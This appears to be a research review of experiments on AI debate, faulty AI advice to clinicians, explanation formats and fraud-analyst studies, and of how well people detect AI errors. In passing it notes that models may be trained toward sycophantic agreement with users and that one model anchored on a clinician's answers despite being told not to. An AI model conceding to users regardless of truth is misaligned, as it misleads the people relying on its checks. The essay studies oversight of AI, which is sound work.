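Evaluative AI leaves the user to look for objections, whereas in a debate a second AI system raises them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it.

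Early tests of debate gave mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates without full access to the relevant text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in that setting. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such private information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

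*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19, and half were sceptical of it. They assessed factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single adviser, who argued for a position that was right about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

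After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage among people who accepted the consensus (final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with a single adviser), but the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant among sceptics (69.0% and 64.3%).

The single-adviser sessions show what happened when people questioned one fluent system that was sometimes wrong.

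| Adviser's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| True | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| False | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| False | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Although judges could ask the adviser anything, across all rows they rejected only 37% of its false positions, along with 16% of its true ones.

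The comparison favours debate, however, because few people would consult an adviser that is right only half the time. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability *p*, their accuracy would be

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

This equals the 70% accuracy of debate when *p* is about 0.70. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%, which is higher than with debate. But they would still accept 63% of the adviser's errors, while the false position won only about 30% of the debates. People would probably also trust a better adviser more, and so reject even fewer of its errors.

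In the latest research, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 non-experts as judges. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

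These results support debate less strongly than they first appear to. The percentages imply that the main debate experiment had 92 judges. Their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused them would have raised it towards 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is about 1.5 standard errors above guessing and not clearly different from the final score with a single adviser. When the researchers asked about a related statement after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but not significantly. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

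Neither study isolates the value of asking questions. Judges in the Covid study could question the advisers in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an opponent. Judges in the newer study only read the debate. The studies also did not recruit people for their domain expertise.

### When arguing both sides misleads

A system that has to produce objections will produce them for right answers too. This matters more when the system is usually right. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and people respond to it as Palod and colleagues' participants responded to theirs. People who saw both sides would reject about 27 of the 50 wrong answers and 307 of the 950 right ones, while people who saw the trace would reject about 23 wrong answers and 238 right ones. The two-sided format would catch about four more errors but raise about 70 more false alarms. If a specialist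 needs ten minutes to resolve each false alarm, the extra ones would take more than 11 hours.

The order of the arguments may also affect the judgement, and in the exam study the case against the answer always came last. Earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously and swapped the order of their arguments.

The more persuasive argument is also not always the true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the finding in its title from debates judged by a language model. If this holds for human judges, debate should help when the model's beliefs are correct, but when the model is mistaken, the side defending the mistake may be more persuasive. Carro and colleagues also found that when groups of similar judges discussed a debate, a minority with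 the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when those with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in more diverse groups.

For fault localisation, a more basic danger is that both sides may accept the same false premise. Suppose the physician with the doubtful readmission score asks for the arguments on each side. One adviser cites the patient's six admissions and her age. The other replies that her condition is stable and that her daughter has moved in to look after her. The physician might weigh these points and correctly decide that the score is too high. But both advisers took the six admissions from the same record, so neither had reason to mention that four of them were day visits. She would have detected the error without learning that it came from a rule that counts day visits as admissions,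 which will cause more errors.

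## Clinicians given faulty AI advice

Clinicians can often check an answer against their own knowledge, which few people in the exam and debate experiments could do. Since 2022, several trials have given clinicians AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They resisted the wrong advice better than the lay participants in the loan study did, but it still lowered their accuracy, and explanations did little to prevent this.

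### A bias visible in the explanation

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

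They then saw six cases with model predictions, three from a sound model and three from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had responded to. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
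| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the sound model helped it. Based on the results without explanations, clinicians would do better to ignore the AI if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20).

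Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but this was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. They also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the sound model. If they had helped clinicians recognise the bias, one would expect a clearly larger gain with the biased model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect thin bones with old age, suspect that the model was treating age as a sign of disease, and discount its prediction. The image helped only with the first step, and the clinician could not ask whether the prediction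 would change for a younger patient with the same lungs.

Highlighted images have added little in other settings too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a highlighted image was added to the prediction. The last increase was not significant. Some trials of explanations can't show whether they help clinicians find errors. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct.

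### Planted errors in a language model's advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a similar test with a language model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

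Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

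These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. Suppose the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, and the six cases were about equally hard. Then

accuracy with planted errors = (2 × 76.1%) − 90.5% = 61.7%.

So physicians probably still reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases with bad advice, either because they rejected it or because they never consulted it. They may also have done no worse than they would have without AI. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI, so their study is stronger evidence that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate than they would be on their own.

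A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with similar training. All the physicians received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

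Unlike most explanations, the traffic light gave physicians evidence about whether the advice was correct. It showed them where to look, but not which fact or step was wrong. It would also miss an error if the other models made it too. The published average combines sound and faulty advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians also rejected good advice more often.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

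*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan of each patient. A control group had no AI advice. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

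The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. But this conclusion doesn't fit their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. The ranges below cover advice with both correct and incorrect explanations. Figures for the list refer to its top diagnosis.

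| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Wrong diagnosis rejected | Right diagnosis rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 15 | 69% to 75% | 10% to 19% |
| Ranked list | 13 | 20% to 37% | 12% to 25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 70% | 6% to 9% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no real explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them accept right diagnoses more often. The radiologists who saw it also had better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right when it had to give step-by-step reasoning. One case in 20 can account for up to 5 percentage points, so better advice could explain a good part of the 7-point gap.

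Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The step-by-step group kept its advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and explanation were correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. On those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with only a diagnosis.

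The radiologists also did not seem to read the reasoning closely. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it contained a mistake. They may have judged the diagnosis against the scan and ignored the reasoning, which would be sensible but would not help them find a faulty step. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained substantial errors.

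The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, since considering several diagnoses is normal medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. Alternatively, the seven cases where the list began with a wrong diagnosis may have been the ones where mistakes were most tempting. The result isn't direct evidence against Miller's evaluative AI, because this list recommended one diagnosis by putting it at the top.

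### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A physician who doubts a model's reasoning could check its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of such checks by 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the system's choice with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and could change their own answer.

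The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On the reliance measures from the loan study, they scored 64.3% for RAIR (switching to right advice) and 64.6% for RSR (keeping a right answer against wrong advice). Both scores depended strongly on what the physicians thought of the citations.

| Physician's rating | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
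| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one passage supports the system's choice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but when they thought they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had to rate every passage before they could continue, so they had not skipped the evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease and the right drug can look like support even if it doesn't establish the answer.

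The last column covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations. A physician whom the system had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously, so her rating may partly be a result of changing her mind rather than the cause. An experiment could settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely mention the same topic.

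### What experience changes

The dermatology physicians kept 65% of their right answers when the system wrongly disagreed. In the loan study, the groups that saw explanations kept only 11% to 29% of theirs. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and a lay person's correct yes-or-no answer about a loan is often a guess they have little reason to keep. Still, the gap is what one would expect if knowing the subject gives people a reason to stick with their answers.

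Less expert medical staff often gain more from AI advice. OC Academy describes a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which five thoracic radiologists and five residents each interpreted 93 chest scans, then consulted Gemini 3.0 Pro. According to Omnicuris, the residents benefited most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study in which radiologists' improvement was small and not significant.

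People with more room for improvement gain more from good advice, but they may also be less able to recognise bad advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that, of 185 medical students given AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they apparently knew that it had changed their answers but not whether the change was an improvement.

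A South Korean study with radiologists comes closest to testing whether expertise helps people resist wrong explanations. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that readers who specialised in the relevant kind of scan resisted a wrong diagnosis that came with a well-written explanation, while readers without that background tended to accept it. Spitzer and colleagues found that the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was similar for general and specialised radiologists, and for those with more and less than 12 years in radiology. Those comparisons concern overall accuracy, so they don't show who was better at rejecting wrong advice.

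Experience with a particular system can also change how people treat it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful. These averages obscure large differences between people with the same training, as some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags and others almost none.

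### A system that sets out the disagreement

The explanations in these trials were mostly static, and the trials with planted errors did not test whether questioning the AI helped physicians find those errors. Trials that let physicians talk to a language model have contained no planted errors.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. Some researchers thought the physicians lacked skill in prompting it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that organised the conversation for physicians.

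The physician and the system each analyse the case. The system then produces a table showing whether each candidate diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both. The table also gives brief comments on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The physician can ask about anything in the table or in either analysis. The system does not trace a disagreement to a particular fact or rule, as the Covid Advice System does, so the physician has to find the source by asking further questions.

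Everett and colleagues tested the system with 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, on up to six cases based on real patients. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave the system their answers and could revise them. Graders who did not know the source of each response scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

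Physicians who started with ordinary sources scored 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI, though some of that improvement could be due to looking at the case again. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with the AI. Years of experience made no significant difference.

Among physicians who consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). The 8% is a warning, but it is not a rate of over-reliance, because the paper does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. A physician whose score fell may have dropped a good idea because of bad advice, or misapplied good advice.

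The trial also can't show how much the dialogue contributed, because no group received the table without the chance to ask questions. Fourteen of the 43 physicians who consulted the AI second asked it nothing beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its response. The earlier trial used the same cases and scoring but is an imperfect comparison, because 32% of its participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial.

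### Consulting the AI first or second

The group that consulted the AI first scored 3.0 percentage points higher overall (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, it scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026). Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results, where diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis but helped little afterwards.

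The advantage of consulting the AI first might shrink or reverse on cases where the AI is wrong, because people tend to stay close to the first opinion they hear, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring usually helps when the system scores 87%, but it could do more harm with one of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models. Everett and colleagues' trial can't test this, so it doesn't show that the AI should always go first.

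If the physician goes first, the AI may anchor on her diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the model was given the clinician's answers with 29 in which it was not. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. They had instructed the model to disregard the clinician's answers while making its own analysis, but this evidently did not prevent the anchoring. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can make the AI's advice better or worse.

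A system meant to expose disagreements has a serious problem if its model adopts the physician's diagnosis. Suppose a physician has missed a blood clot and diagnosed pneumonia. An independent analysis might include the clot, and the table would show the difference. If the model adopts her diagnosis instead, the table shows agreement, and she has less reason to ask a question than if she had worked alone.

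One remedy is to run the model on the case without her answer, store its analysis, and compare the two only after both are complete. She would still commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the AI could not copy hers. The two could still share some mistakes. In Song and colleagues' study, Gemini received only the readers' written descriptions of the scans, so it could not have found a small nodule that a reader had overlooked.

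### What a clinician can check

One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial corrected the AI's statement that a patient had a fever, pointing out that the case description did not say so. The patient felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The model's immediate reply accepted the correction and revised its interpretation of the symptoms.

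The physician could settle this from the record. Clinicians can also check other parts of an explanation against evidence outside the conversation. They can look for a reported shadow on the scan, compare a proposed mechanism with known physiology, or read a guideline to see whether it recommends the treatment. The AI's reply is a poor substitute for this evidence. Everett and colleagues note that training can reward language models for agreeing with users, so a model might have conceded just as readily if the physician had been wrong about the temperature.

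Medical training doesn't reveal what a model has learned. A physician knows that thin bones don't cause pneumonia, but she can't tell from one patient whether the model treats them as a sign of it. A fluent explanation that the prediction came from the lungs wouldn't settle this, since it might not reflect how the model made the prediction. She would need to see how the prediction changes when someone alters the X-ray or the patient's recorded age, or whether the model makes more mistakes with older patients. TalkToModel could answer questions like these for a classifier that used tables of patient data. None of these clinical trials gave physicians both such a tool and a model with a known bias.

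In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for relying less on explanations produced after the fact and for having qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Testing across many patients could reveal that a model fails with people over 80, even if nobody knows why. This requires outcomes that show who was right, and those can be ambiguous. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans of these cases within 30 days, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have gone by the second scan.

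## Fraud analysts: how study design changed a result, and how to test with experts

Fraud is a good subject for testing explanations with professionals because an online shop usually learns which payments were fraudulent when the owner of a stolen card disputes the charge. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with three fraud analysts. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated it with the same analysts, shop and explanation methods, but they made the task more like the analysts' real job and reached a different conclusion.

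Both studies used static explanations, and neither asked the analysts to find faults in the model. They are still useful for testing explanatory dialogue, because they show how much a study's design can change its result.

### Three analysts and a risk score

The shop's model gave every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approved payments that scored below 500 and rejected those above 617, and analysts reviewed the rest.

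Jesus and colleagues first had the analysts judge 200 payments from the transaction details alone, such as the shipping address and the card's history. The analysts then judged another 200 with the model's score, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME and SHAP, which TalkToModel also used, and from TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

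Accuracy fell from 62.0% with the details alone to 51.0% with the score, while the average time per payment fell from about 60 seconds to 45. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%. The explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score without explanations was statistically significant.

The methods also gave different reasons for the same scores. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME cited the same feature in almost 90% of its explanations. So an analyst who asked a dialogue system why a score was high could get quite different answers depending on which method the system used.

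### The same job, made more realistic

| Design choice | 2021 study | 2022 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate among reviewed payments |
| Main measure of success | Accuracy and time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Analysts' options | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Comparison conditions | Details only, score only | The same, plus explanations listing random or irrelevant features |
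| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue that wrong decisions lose, divided by the revenue the shop would earn if every decision were right. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated what each decision earns or loses from the shop's data and conversations with the analysts. Approving a good payment is worth four times its value, because satisfied customers come back. Blocking a good payment loses 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way. Missing a fraud costs three times its value.

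Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, three of them fraudulent, and approves them all. The 17 good payments are worth 17 × $400 = $6,800, and the three frauds cost 3 × $300 = $900, so the regret is about 13%. Her accuracy is 85%, higher than the analysts achieved in any condition of the 2022 study, but their regret was lower, at 8.9% to 11.6%. The lower regret suggests that analysts earn the shop money, even though it would get higher accuracy by approving every payment without them.

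The table gives the main results. Its second column of figures recalculates the 2021 accuracy for a fraud rate of 15%, assuming that analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of good payments:

accuracy = 0.15 × share of frauds caught + 0.85 × (1 − share of good payments blocked).

| What analysts saw | 2021 accuracy, as reported | 2021 accuracy, at 15% fraud | 2022 accuracy | 2022 regret | 2022 seconds per payment |
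| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details only | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Score | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

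In 2022, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy or regret, but it made the analysts slower.

### What each change did

The score looked less valuable under the new measure of success. It raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points but lowered regret by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from blocking fewer good payments, and blocking a good payment is a relatively cheap mistake.

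The researchers could gauge analysts' confidence by how often they escalated payments. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes of a senior analyst's time for each escalation, so this drop explains about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment. Adding explanations did not reduce escalations further. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone, so the explanations would have looked successful if the researchers had only asked about confidence.

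The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos. Some listed details such as the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts rated the information in the placebos as much worse than that in the real explanations, so they could tell that something was wrong, but they made about equally good decisions with both. The study therefore found no evidence that the content of the real explanations helped them.

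Changing the share of fraud had a more complicated effect. In the reported 2021 results, analysts did best with the details alone. When those results are recalculated for 15% fraud, analysts did slightly better with each of the three explanations than with the details alone. But the score still seems to have done harm in 2021 after the recalculation, so the arithmetic of the fraud rate can't explain why it helped in 2022. Analysts may have judged differently when fraud was as rare as they were used to. The 2021 drop may also have been partly chance (*p* = 0.08), and by 2022 the analysts had more practice with the task. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change reversed the result.

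The two studies found clearly opposite effects from the score, but their results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest in the later paper. They write that the first study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but that study's own tests showed no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

The later study was also less able to detect a change in missed fraud than its larger samples suggest. Each condition had 500 payments, 15% of them fraudulent, which gives about 75 frauds, compared with about 150 for each explanation in 2021. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. With so few frauds, a gap of about ten points could easily be chance, but the explanations could also have made analysts miss more fraud, and the study was too small to tell.

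Both experiments ran their conditions in a fixed order. Of the explanations in the 2022 experiment, analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos. In the interviews, one analyst reported no longer using explanations that didn't make sense. Another double-checked them, which takes time. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other data, and information about how accurate similar explanations had been on earlier payments. A dialogue could offer both, but analysts couldn't ask questions in either study.

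### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task, as in the fraud studies. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task, as in the bike-rental experiment. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal measure, such as the faithfulness score that TalkToModel uses to choose an explanation.

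The cheaper levels can rule out poor methods before they take up experts' time, but success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The fraud studies also show that recruiting professionals is not enough. The 2021 study used real analysts, a real model and real payments, but its unrealistic fraud rate made its accuracy figures hard to apply to the job.

Few papers on explainable AI test their methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method with people. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues also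 cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated their methods with users.

Their description of the 128 studies may be more informative than the percentage. Thirteen studies did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three domain experts, and many did not disclose how participants were related to the researchers. Some compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one with grammatical or logical errors.

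Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis. People who received predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person given explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person given predictions alone about 52.5% of the time. The advantage over predictions alone was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk.

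*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically, is more favourable. It reports that AI improved people's performance more in studies where the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). However, this compares different studies, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models. Haag's comparison is more direct because each study had its own control group.

Explanations may add little because they tell people what they already know. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the most an explanation could improve decisions. It reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found that the explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgements had missed. A large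 improvement was therefore unlikely, however well people used the explanations.

The two fraud studies tested lists of features. Later work with experts has covered other kinds of support, including in the clinical trials with faulty advice. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on controlled experiments in which experts used AI advice. Their results suggest that an expert and an AI working together can outperform either alone if both perform at similarly high levels.

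### Setting up a test of a dialogue

A hospital testing whether a dialogue helps physicians find faults in its program for scoring patients' readmission risk should recruit physicians who plan discharges and didn't help build the program. Students might not recognise a day visit for an infusion, and a developer might already know the program's counting rule. The cases should be past records with their usual gaps and inconsistencies, since a tidy summary could make a fault unrealistically easy to spot. Using past records also ensures that a planted error can't harm a patient.

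Next, the hospital has to find out which scores are wrong, without relying on the program or its explanations. Two specialists could audit each record separately, without seeing the score, and a third could settle disagreements. If the auditors saw the program's explanation first, it might persuade them too, and the test would count a persuasive error as a correct answer. The hospital can't judge a score only by whether the patient later came back, because about 30% of patients with a 70% risk won't.

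The test needs both seeded and natural faults. When researchers seed a fault, such as an altered counting rule, they know exactly what participants should find, and can run the program with and without the fault to see which scores change. But they may unintentionally plant the kinds of fault that their dialogue is good at exposing. Natural faults guard against this, although the auditors may not always be able to trace them to a cause, so researchers who used only natural faults might be unable to score localisation.

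Wrong scores should be about as common in the study as in practice. If an audit finds that one score in five is wrong, each physician should see about four correct scores for every wrong one. A higher rate would save time, but physicians would learn to expect errors. The researchers should also use many faults and give each physician a different selection. Otherwise, one unusually obvious fault could decide the result.

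Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should ask the dialogue system the relevant questions themselves and check that its answers contain the clue to each fault. They should also check that the answers are faithful by comparing them with the program's calculations. If an answer omits the clue or gives a false reason, physicians could miss the fault even after asking the right questions.

The study with physicians then needs at least three versions of the program. One group sees only the score, another also has a static page, and the third has the dialogue. Without the score-only group, the researchers could credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study of anaesthetists, which compared predictions plus explanations with no AI.

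The static page should be as good as the researchers can make it and contain all the information the dialogue can give. For the readmission score, that includes the six admissions with their dates and types, the counting rule, and the effect of removing each admission. Otherwise the dialogue may do better only because it contains more information, as it did in the Covid study when the proof tree was a single node. The facts also have to be equally up to date in both versions, and worded the same way where possible, so that the main difference is whether physicians choose what to see by asking.

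Two more groups could help if there are enough participants. One would use an assistant that gives true but irrelevant answers, to test whether merely having a conversation changes decisions. The other would question the program's developer, following Doshi-Velez and Kim's recommendation to compare a system's explanations with explanations from people. If physicians in that group still miss half of the wrong scores, the hospital shouldn't expect much more from software.

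### What to record

For each case, a physician should say whether the score is right, point to anything she thinks is wrong and decide what to do for the patient. Someone who doesn't know which version she used should grade her answer.

| Record | How | Mistake this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Share of wrong scores that physicians reject | Treating high overall accuracy as proof that they catch errors |
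| False alarms | Share of sound scores that physicians reject | Mistaking general suspicion for skill |
| Localisation | Whether the physician names the faulty fact or rule | Counting a lucky or unexplained rejection as a diagnosis of the fault |
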